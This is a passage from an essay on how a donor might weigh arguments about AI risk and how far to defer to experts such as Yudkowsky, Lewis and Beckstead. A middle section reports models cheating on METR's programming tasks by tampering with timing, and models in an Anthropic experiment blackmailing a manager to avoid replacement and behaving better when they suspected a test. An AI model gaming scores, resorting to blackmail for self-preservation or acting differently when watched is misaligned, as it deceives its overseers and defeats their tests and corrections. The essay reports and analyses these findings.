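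### Multiplying the steps

The argument also has six premises, and the doubts about each one compound. If the donor gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the probability that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each it is 53%. At 60% each it is just under 5%, and 5% happens to be the median researcher's estimate in 2016. She could therefore think each claim in *Superintelligence* more likely true than not and still think catastrophe unlikely.

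This is a good reason to avoid certainty but not to dismiss the concern, since 5% would still be a terrible risk. Multiplying the probabilities can also make the estimate too low. The premises support one another, because a machine able to overpower humanity could probably also fool its examiners, so a reader who treats her doubts about the two as independent will underestimate the risk. Dividing the argument into more premises can lower the estimate too. If she splits each premise in two and gives every half 80%, the total falls to 7%, although nothing about AI has changed.

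There may also be several ways for AI to lead to disaster. Garfinkel discussed AI causing a war between great powers or fixing a bad political order in place, neither of which requires AI to escape human control. If three independent dangers each have a 10% chance, there is a 27% chance that at least one happens. So the arithmetic helps a donor find the step she doubts most, but the total depends too much on how she draws up the list.

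### Danaher's comparison with theology

John Danaher, who taught law in Galway, raised the most interesting philosophical objection to the premise that tests would not reveal the danger. He was criticizing one step in the argument of Bostrom's book. He did not object to taking AI risk seriously, and he distanced himself from people who mock it as a religion.

Critics had suggested keeping an advanced AI in a sealed simulation and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might realize it was being tested and behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He called this the "treacherous turn". The machine might also hide its abilities and deliberately fail some of the harder tests.

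Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God. Atheists argue that some suffering, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose and so probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. "Sceptical theists" reply that humans know too little to infer that the suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom similarly appeals to a mind much greater than ours to argue that we cannot infer that an AI is safe from how safe it seems.

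The theists' defence has a well-known problem. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If he believes that any suffering may serve a greater good he can't see, he has no basis for deciding whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may lead to similar paralysis. If a machine can hide its intelligence, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might have been biding its time in 2015.

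Danaher sees two ways to take this. The conclusion may be absurd, in which case Bostrom should give up or revise the idea, and engineers should go on trusting careful tests as they always have. Or Bostrom may be right about how little we can know of such a mind, in which case we should be even more frightened than he is and shut down AI research at once. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He asks how likely a possibility must be to count in this debate, and thinks the participants have set that threshold very low.

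A middle position is that a test can be weak evidence without being worthless. Suppose a company thinks its new system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a safe system always passes. If an unsafe system would pass one time in ten, a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to 91%. If an unsafe system can fake safe behaviour well enough to pass nine times in ten, a pass raises it only to 53%. Watson could not fake good behaviour, so its good behaviour was strong evidence. Similarly, employers learn less from a new cashier's honesty when the cashier knows that the manager is watching.

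That reply works as long as machines become good at deception gradually. Their early attempts should then be clumsy, and people should catch some of them and learn to discount the tests. If one system goes from harmless to brilliant in a week, people will get no such warning. So Danaher's objection and Garfinkel's depend largely on the same factual question, which the donor of 2014 could not have answered.

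### What AI systems did later

In 2014 no AI system was capable enough to test most of these premises, but by 2025 some were. In June 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that several leading models had cheated on its programming tasks. One model, asked to make a piece of code run faster, found the answer that the scoring program had already computed, submitted it, and tampered with the timing. When METR's staff asked the model whether this was what the user wanted, its answer was no.

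This is close to what Russell described. The score measured some of what the testers cared about, and the system got a high score by sacrificing the rest. It also supports GiveWell's point that a machine may understand what people mean and still do something else.

In the same month Anthropic published an experiment on models from several companies, including its own. Researchers gave each model a job at an imaginary firm, with access to the firm's email, and let it discover that a manager intended to replace it. Many of the models sometimes resorted to blackmail. That gives some support to the premise that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. But the researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to protect its position, and the human writing used to train such systems includes many stories in which a cornered character resorts to blackmail.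 Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

One of its models blackmailed the manager far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If a system behaves better when it suspects a test, the test is less informative, even if the system has no secret plan. In 2015 Danaher could reasonably call it far-fetched to worry that a machine might recognise when it was being tested, but ten years later this was an ordinary difficulty in testing AI. Amodei's admission about Anthropic shows that misbehaviour also occurs outside invented firms.

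These reports support the broad concern that training can produce capable systems which pursue something other than what their makers wanted. They give much less support to the scenarios of 2014, in which a finished superintelligence is given a one-line goal, such as making paperclips, and pursues only that. The systems that misbehaved had learned human preferences in great detail, as Garfinkel expected, and they pursue many aims inconsistently. No single system has moved far ahead of the others either. The four leading models were level on the programming test whose results surprised forecasters in late 2025. A leap could still come if AI takes over AI research, which most of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 feared. In METR's and Anthropic's tests, people noticed the misbehaviour and could still do something about it, so the tests are no evidence that a machine could escape correction.

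Suppose the donor began, as before, with a 30% probability that the concern was sound. She might think that such misbehaviour had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 if the concern was sound and a 50% chance if it wasn't, because a nuisance that engineers will eventually fix would look much the same at this stage. Her estimate should then rise to about 44%. It would rise further if she had believed, like the least worried researchers of 2015, that software would never behave this way.

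In 2018, Garfinkel warned about "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons keep changing, which may be a sign of motivated reasoning. The warning applies to anyone who has believed in the danger since 2014. A donor who once cited the paperclip factory and now cites METR has changed her reasons, though she may have been responding properly to new evidence. She can check by asking whether she would have given less to AI safety if the models of 2025 had passed every test honestly, or would have said they were only pretending.

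## Deference and the habit of independent reasoning

Effective altruists admired people who judged arguments for themselves, and much of the movement's appeal lay in its disregard for convention, for example by giving to strangers abroad instead of the local hospital. But they also trusted doctors on vaccines and economists on trade, and a donor who bought malaria nets had probably read GiveWell's recommendation rather than the trials behind it. These habits rarely clashed, because malaria experts agreed with the evidence on nets.

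Deference to experts and the habit of independent reasoning conflicted over AI. Someone who rejected the opinion of epidemiologists after reading one persuasive book would have got little sympathy from other effective altruists. But an effective altruist who read *Superintelligence* and then dismissed the opinion of machine-learning researchers was doing much the same thing. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much weight people should give their own reading of an argument.

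### Beckstead's prior

Nick Beckstead proposed a compromise in *Common sense as a prior* (2013). He advised readers to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they wanted accurate views and had the reader's evidence. He called the standards of such people "elite common sense" and treated them as a prior, the starting point before adding one's own evidence. He said many of the ideas came from Karnofsky, so the post is probably the closest thing to a theory of how Karnofsky was treating AI risk at the time.

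Beckstead argued that people should choose whom to trust by signs that almost anyone would accept, such as success in business or science. As a rough guide, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. He warned against choosing the twenty cleverest people you have met, because they will tend to share your blind spots. If someone trusts experts whom most sensible people wouldn't recognise as experts, he counted that person as relying on their own opinion.

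He also thought people should pay more attention to what others believe and less to the reasons they give. Villagers in Java used to treat night blindness in children by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers were baffled that this seemed to work, until they noticed that the villagers then fed the child the rest of the liver, which is full of vitamin A. The treatment worked, but not for the reason the villagers believed. An AI researcher who gives a poor reason for being calm might similarly have good instincts about his field.

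Winning an argument is weak evidence that a view is true. The world's cleverest creationist would easily beat an ordinary teenager in a debate about evolution, but the teenager should hardly change his mind. Beckstead judged an unusual view by whether its supporters could convince a wide range of impressive people by fair means.

Beckstead thought that the effective altruism and LessWrong communities had some pretty good people in them, and that elites who knew more about these communities would take them more seriously. But he didn't think elites would be impressed enough to justify high confidence in the communities' stranger views. He had seen people meet one brilliant advocate of an odd theory and move a long way towards it, believing they were being humble. A donor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, meets somebody who says 90%, and settles on about 50% has deferred to that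 person but given too little weight to everybody else's opinion.

His rule is hard to apply to AI risk because of its last clause. In 2013 most well-educated people had presumably never considered AI risk, so the donor had to guess what they would think if they read the arguments, and people who find an argument convincing usually guess that others would too. One reader complained that Beckstead's method also let people settle on an answer first and then pick an elite that agreed with it. Beckstead replied that the elite should be the most generally trustworthy people, which prevents the worst abuses. But those people would often tell the donor to ask an expert, and she would still have to decide who the experts on AI risk were.

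Beckstead admitted that people try harder to be right when mistakes will soon hurt them. That weakens the case for trusting elites about a danger decades away. But it favors the donor's own judgment only if she has good evidence that she is trying harder than they are.

### Lewis's argument for splitting the difference

Gregory Lewis's rule is that people should give their own conviction no more weight than any other peer's, even if they have studied the question. This is much stronger than Beckstead's prior.

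His main argument rests on Adam and Beatrice, with their 0.8 and 0.4 for the oak. Lewis asks what would happen if they had the same disagreement about 10,000 trees. A standard way to score their forecasts is to take the gap between each forecast and the truth (1 for an oak, 0 for anything else), square it, and average the results, so that lower scores are better. If a share p of the trees are oaks, the scores are

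Adam: 0.64 − 0.6p

Beatrice: 0.16 + 0.2p

Meeting at 0.6: 0.36 − 0.2p

The average of Adam's score and Beatrice's is 0.40 − 0.2p, so the midpoint of their estimates beats it by 0.04 whatever p is. If 80% of the trees are oaks, Adam would have done better by ignoring Beatrice, scoring 0.16 instead of 0.20. But if only half are oaks, he would have done worse by ignoring her, scoring 0.34 instead of 0.26. Adam has no reason to think he is the better judge, so he should use the midpoint.

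Lewis argues that taking the average doesn't waste what Adam knows about leaves, because Adam's 0.8 already sums up that knowledge. If Adam then nudges the average upwards because the leaves look so oak-like, he is counting the leaves twice.

The benefit grows with numbers. If people's errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of how many there are, so ten people do about three times as well as one, and a hundred do ten times as well. (As with Hawking, Musk and Gates, people who make the same mistakes gain much less from averaging.)

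Averaging peers' estimates can give the wrong answer when the peers have different evidence. In a footnote, Lewis imagines two people who want to know whether a pair of hidden coins both came up heads. Each sees one coin, which is heads, and so puts the probability at 1/2. The average is also 1/2, but once they hear each other's estimates they can both be certain, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero. Lewis thinks that a better formula would usually give roughly the same answer as averaging. That seems right for Adam and Beatrice, who had shared all their reasons, but it is less clear for a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher who each have half of the relevant evidence.

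Lewis did leave room for new ideas. In his view, someone who thinks she has an argument the experts have missed should publish it and see whether they change their minds. If they don't, she should conclude that the argument was weaker than she thought. He also relayed a suggestion for settling such disputes with a bet. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case, and the sceptic pays the expert's fee if the expert is persuaded. Otherwise the contrarian pays.

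The publication of *Superintelligence* came close to being such a test for AI risk, and the result was mixed. By the 2016 survey, most machine-learning researchers accepted that there was a real problem but didn't think it urgent, so a contrarian who had bet on them coming to share his view would have been right only on the first point.

Lewis also saw that it can be hard to tell who the experts are. If someone in the early 1940s had asked explosives specialists whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible, most would presumably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He advised looking at what happens when the two groups talk, and whether people tend to move from one opinion to the other. On AI, the best-known changes of mind among leading researchers, such as Bengio's, have been towards worry. But Garfinkel, who knew the classic arguments as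 well as anyone, became less convinced by them.

The policy has drawbacks, and Lewis admits some of them. A modest person is slow to accept a true new idea because she has to wait for her peers to accept it. He thinks the delay is worth it to avoid false ideas, since more mavericks are wrong than right. A second problem is that few philosophers who study disagreement hold a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and be less modest. Lewis has no full answer and proposes, a little sheepishly, an exception for beliefs about modesty itself.

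### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

At about the same time, Yudkowsky argued the opposite in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He wrote that some groups of experts are badly placed to find the truth or act on it, and that an outsider can sometimes tell which. He recommended looking at what the people in charge gain by being right. For instance, the governors of the Bank of Japan would gain little personally from a monetary policy that made the country richer, so he thought it was not very arrogant to say their policy was wrong.

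The same reasoning gives an outsider some grounds for doubting machine-learning researchers about long-run danger. Researchers advance by making systems work, and in 2015 none would have been promoted for noticing that a system might be dangerous in 2060. But this doesn't show that outsiders would judge the danger better. Lewis pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken his argument about Japan from a recognised authority, so Yudkowsky had chosen between experts rather than overruled them all.

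Yudkowsky also attacked the idea that people should treat themselves as average. As he understood modesty, a person should ask how often people who believe they reason well are right, and ignore anything more specific she knows about herself. By that rule, he said, you should think there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now, because people spend about a third of their lives asleep and sleepers often believe they are awake. You don't, because what you see, such as the salad in front of you, is far more detailed than anything in your dreams. Similarly, a person who has studied common errors of judgement and practised avoiding them can take that into account when judging how well she reasons.

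This is a good reply to somebody who says that we should all consider ourselves average. But Lewis's version lets people weigh evidence of skill, and he would give more weight to a forecaster with a proven record. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about whether having read about biases and practised avoiding them is good evidence of skill. Someone who has done this may reason better, but may also just feel more confident.

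Yudkowsky then asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky said that if a person may reject the majority view on God this way, he has already claimed the right to decide when to trust himself. Beckstead, who had struggled with the same example, argued that religious belief was rarer among the most trustworthy people, but admitted that his reasons felt "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses". Lewis, asked for a figure, put the probability of God's existence at about 0.1. He discounted believers who had mostly copied their belief, and philosophers of religion who had mostly chosen the subject because they already believed. These adjustments are sensible, but they require a good deal of independent judgement.

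Yudkowsky did defer to some people. His colleague Anna Salamon once told him to find some volunteers and improvise a lesson on ignoring sunk costs (money or effort already spent), but he spent two months writing a script instead. It failed badly, and from then on he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He treated Bostrom similarly. This seems a reasonable way to learn whom to trust, but it works only for people one has watched closely, who are usually friends, and Beckstead would have called it relying on one's own opinion.

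A reader of the chapter objected that neither Yudkowsky nor Salamon was an expert on teaching and that they should have asked an experienced teacher. Others replied that the organisation Salamon went on to lead had a founder trained in maths and science education, and that no profession obviously specialised in teaching people to reason. Effective altruists had the same difficulty with AI risk, which no profession obviously specialised in either.

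### The exchange under Lewis's essay

In the comments under Lewis's essay, John Halstead, another effective altruist, offered AI risk as a case where strong modesty gives the wrong answer. He said many of the arguments he had heard from AI researchers were very weak and had hardly changed his mind, yet if he followed strong modesty, he would have to move towards their view anyway.

Lewis accepted this. He said he would have to weigh up who was expert in what, but he didn't mind moving towards the more sceptical researchers even when the arguments didn't seem to justify it, because people who defer to experts in similar cases do better than people who don't. Deferring in this way could change a donor's estimate by a very large amount. If her own reading gives her 30%, and she counts herself as one voice among twenty peers who all say 5%, she ends up at about 6%.

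Halstead replied that whether people are peers depends partly on how well they handle the arguments. If an apparently clever person denies something obvious, you would trust her less on the next question, so it would be strange not to trust her less on this one. If the sceptics' arguments about AI are bad, their opinion should count for less.

Lewis worried that this lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. A crank who believes there are no more real numbers than whole numbers could conclude that mathematicians are fools because they disagree with him. In Halstead's example, the claim is also obvious to nearly everyone else, and Lewis thinks this agreement is what justifies the low opinion of the person who denies it.

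Both are right about their own examples, and AI risk falls somewhere between those examples. Etzioni treated a poll about dates as if it were a poll about danger. Anyone could see that mistake, so the donor could fairly trust him a little less. But when Ng said he saw no path from current software to a dangerous machine, she couldn't tell whether he was being obtuse or knew something she didn't. She could safely trust an expert less for a mistake that a neutral person would also recognise, but not for being less excited by *Superintelligence* than she was.

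Another reader doubted that so much was at stake, and cited the 2016 survey as evidence that AI researchers and effective altruists weren't far apart on the probability of an intelligence explosion. The reader thought the researchers were just more inclined to ignore anything less than about 10% likely. If so, a donor could accept the researchers' estimate and still set her own priorities.

### What one success proves

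Lewis and one of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that track records should settle the matter but disagreed about how good Yudkowsky's was. The defender thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had done so well that their success was evidence against modesty. Lewis credited the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, with "one big win (re. AI)" but little else. He said that experts on free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics were usually unimpressed by the rationalists' answers. The defender cited MIRI's work on decision theory as another success, but Lewis replied that academic decision theorists who had seen it were lukewarm at best.

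We can learn little about a method from one success unless we know how often the method failed. Suppose a group takes up ten unpopular positions using a poor method, so that each has only a 10% chance of being right. It still has a 65% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The probability of getting exactly one right out of ten is 39% with this method, but under 0.2% with a good method that is right 60% of the time, because the good method would nearly always produce more successes. So one success in ten attempts would be strong evidence that the method is bad, while one success in one attempt would favour the good method by six to one.

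Nobody has made an agreed list of the rationalists' unpopular positions, so the calculation can't be done for them. Carl Shulman, who had helped Lewis with the essay, took a more careful view than either side. He thought Yudkowsky had achieved several striking successes but was too ready to assume that institutions were failing, and should check more often for good reasons behind what they do. He thought Yudkowsky had checked properly before taking a side on quantum mechanics, but not on nutrition.

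There is also some selection bias in which groups people ask about. Many small communities held strange views in 2005, and hardly anyone now debates the methods of those that were wrong about everything.

Lewis didn't say what the win on AI consisted of. By 2017 no AI had caused or nearly caused a catastrophe, so Yudkowsky couldn't have won by predicting one. He had drawn attention to a problem early, and many respectable people had later decided it was worth studying. That is an achievement, but the evidence for it in 2017 was mostly that other people now agreed with him. If their agreement counts in Yudkowsky's favour, it is hard to see why their continuing doubts about the size of the danger shouldn't count against him.

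Lewis compared the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who lose money on most of their bets and make it back on a few. Investors can get rich this way, but if they believed every pitch they funded, they would usually be wrong. The comparison suggests that the movement did well to pay for some early research on AI risk, but not that members should have believed Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger.

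### How deference makes a group less accurate

Even if each person would do better by deferring, a group can do worse when everyone defers, because people count some opinions twice. Charlie did this with Adam's opinion in the oak example.

The error gets much bigger in a long line of people. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of a cow one after another, and each announces a mixture of the average guess so far and her own impression. If nobody defers, the first person's impression makes up 1% of the final average. If everyone gives the previous average half the weight, it makes up about 11%. If they give the previous average 90% of the weight, it makes up about 66%. An observer would then see a hundred people in close agreement and feel very confident, although most of that agreement would come from the first person's impression.

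A reader of Lewis's essay ran unpublished simulations with a rule like this and found that individuals usually guessed most accurately when everyone deferred by about 78%. Above that, the group learned so slowly that even individuals' guesses got worse. Below it, each person could do better by repeating the crowd's average, but this hurts the group because it adds no information. The reader's assumptions affect the exact figure, but not the conflict between what helps one person and what helps the group.

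Lewis's remedy is for people to announce their impressions and keep their all-things-considered beliefs for their own decisions. Then the hundredth person can average a hundred independent impressions. It is a good rule, but someone who gives money to MIRI reveals her all-things-considered belief whether she means to or not. Her friends may think she found the argument convincing when she was only following somebody else.

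In most settings people seem to defer too little. One review of experiments found 45 studies in which people gave others' opinions too little weight and four in which they gave them too much. But the participants usually weren't listening to someone they greatly admired, and Lewis thought effective altruists were too modest only towards their own leaders. He said they preached immodesty towards the outside world while showing "fawning obeisance to a small set of people" within the movement. One reader, who had seen excessive deference only in certain cliques, doubted this because the movement was so argumentative.

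### Deference to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky was among the first people to consider AI risk. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) examined how much people should still defer to him. Garfinkel wrote most of it after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that Garfinkel described as expressing the view that we are "all virtually certain to die soon". The essay contained no substantial new arguments, but it caused a great stir. Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect under anyone else's name, and he took this as evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influenced people separately from the reasons he gave for them.

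Garfinkel said it is reasonable to defer to others about AI risk, particularly for people who know little about AI. Yudkowsky was an obvious choice, since he had developed many of the original arguments and had probably thought about them longer than anyone. But Garfinkel also listed some of his older predictions. As a young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction soon and thought his own team might build a general AI before 2010. Later he was confident that AI would advance in a sudden, local leap and wouldn't need much computing power. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

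After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly defended that conclusion. He had picked the examples because they came to mind, had called them "cherry-picked" in the post, and now thought one of them might not belong there. A list of someone's errors is hard to interpret without a list of their successes. But he didn't accept that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was like a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation based on it and because it closely resembled his 2022 predictions about AI.

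Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have accepted it early because he was more confident than the evidence justified. Someone who was sceptical at first and later persuaded has at least shown that he can change his mind. Garfinkel gave Karnofsky as an example.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought that the post missed the point of deference. He argued that anyone who says bold new things about a difficult subject will get some of them wrong, and that people who have never made a bad prediction have often never made an interesting one. He thought the main use of deferring is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky's record on this was outstanding. He added that people look better on track records if they keep quiet, or if they announce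 only what they believe after listening to everyone else. This is awkward for Lewis's remedy, because people who follow it and publish their own impressions will look less accurate than those who don't.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but replied that by 2022 nobody in the movement needed persuading to take AI risk seriously. People were choosing careers, and they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%. Ngo's advice is therefore much more useful for a donor in 2012, who was deciding whether to read about AI at all, than for one ten years later.

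Ngo's strongest evidence for Yudkowsky was that the effective altruism movement had come much closer to his views. This is good evidence only if the members who changed their minds had examined the arguments. If many of them changed their minds because they trusted Yudkowsky, counting them as support for him counts his own opinion more than once.

### Independence or a change of authority

A university student who planned to help build up the field of AI alignment wrote on the movement's forum that their opinions about which research was promising were "entirely copied from a specific Berkeley bubble", and that on other big questions they had believed whatever Open Philanthropy said. The student worried that everyone might be assuming somebody more senior had checked the foundations, with even Open Philanthropy's employees assuming that Karnofsky had done it. Someone who worked on biosecurity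 replied that dozens of hours spent on the big strategic questions in that field had produced only "working hypotheses", and suspected that the same was true elsewhere in the movement, "all the way up".

One student's confession doesn't show how common this was. But the student described rejecting the caution of most machine-learning researchers in deference to another group of experts, without ever assessing the arguments independently.

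Changing authorities can be right, as it was for anyone in the 1940s who stopped asking explosives specialists and asked physicists. The danger is choosing the new authority because of its conclusions. People in the movement often defend their choice by saying that they and their friends have thought about AI risk more than anybody else. Another forum member replied to the student that people in the cryptocurrency business have also thought about cryptocurrency more than anybody else. The ideal panel would be clever, honest people paid well enough to study the subject even if they thought it was nonsense. No such panel exists for AI, though the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project come fairly close. A donor who wanted to defer to people with no prior attachment to the subject should have given those sceptics a lot of weight, even though there were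 only 11 of them.

In a more recent forum argument about MIRI's fundraising, a critic said that Yudkowsky didn't understand deep learning well enough for donors to rely on him. One of MIRI's defenders answered that you can find an expert who will say almost anything, so people who defer should "defer reasonably" and look at the whole range of expert opinion. Expert opinion on AI varied widely, and respected figures such as Geoffrey Hinton were among those worried.

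That is much better advice than deferring to one favourite expert, but it supports less than MIRI wanted. If experts are badly split, a person who defers to all of them should be very unsure, and Yudkowsky was nearly certain. The critic also noted that Hinton shares the general worry about catastrophe but, as far as the critic knew, had never vouched for Yudkowsky's technical knowledge. Trusting Hinton therefore gives a donor a reason to adopt Hinton's estimate, but not Yudkowsky's.

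Some people rejected machine-learning researchers' opinion independently. Yudkowsky and Bostrom must have, because they had hardly anyone to copy. Garfinkel also showed independence by publishing doubts about Bostrom's main argument. It is harder to tell with most effective altruists, because people who have memorised an argument often say the same things as people who understand it.

The donor can check herself by writing down her impression before she asks what anyone else thinks. If she put the risk at 30% after her own reading of *Superintelligence*, and a year later she tells people it is 90%, she should be able to name the arguments or events that changed her mind. If she can name only people, she should ask whether she would have chosen them as judges before she knew their views.
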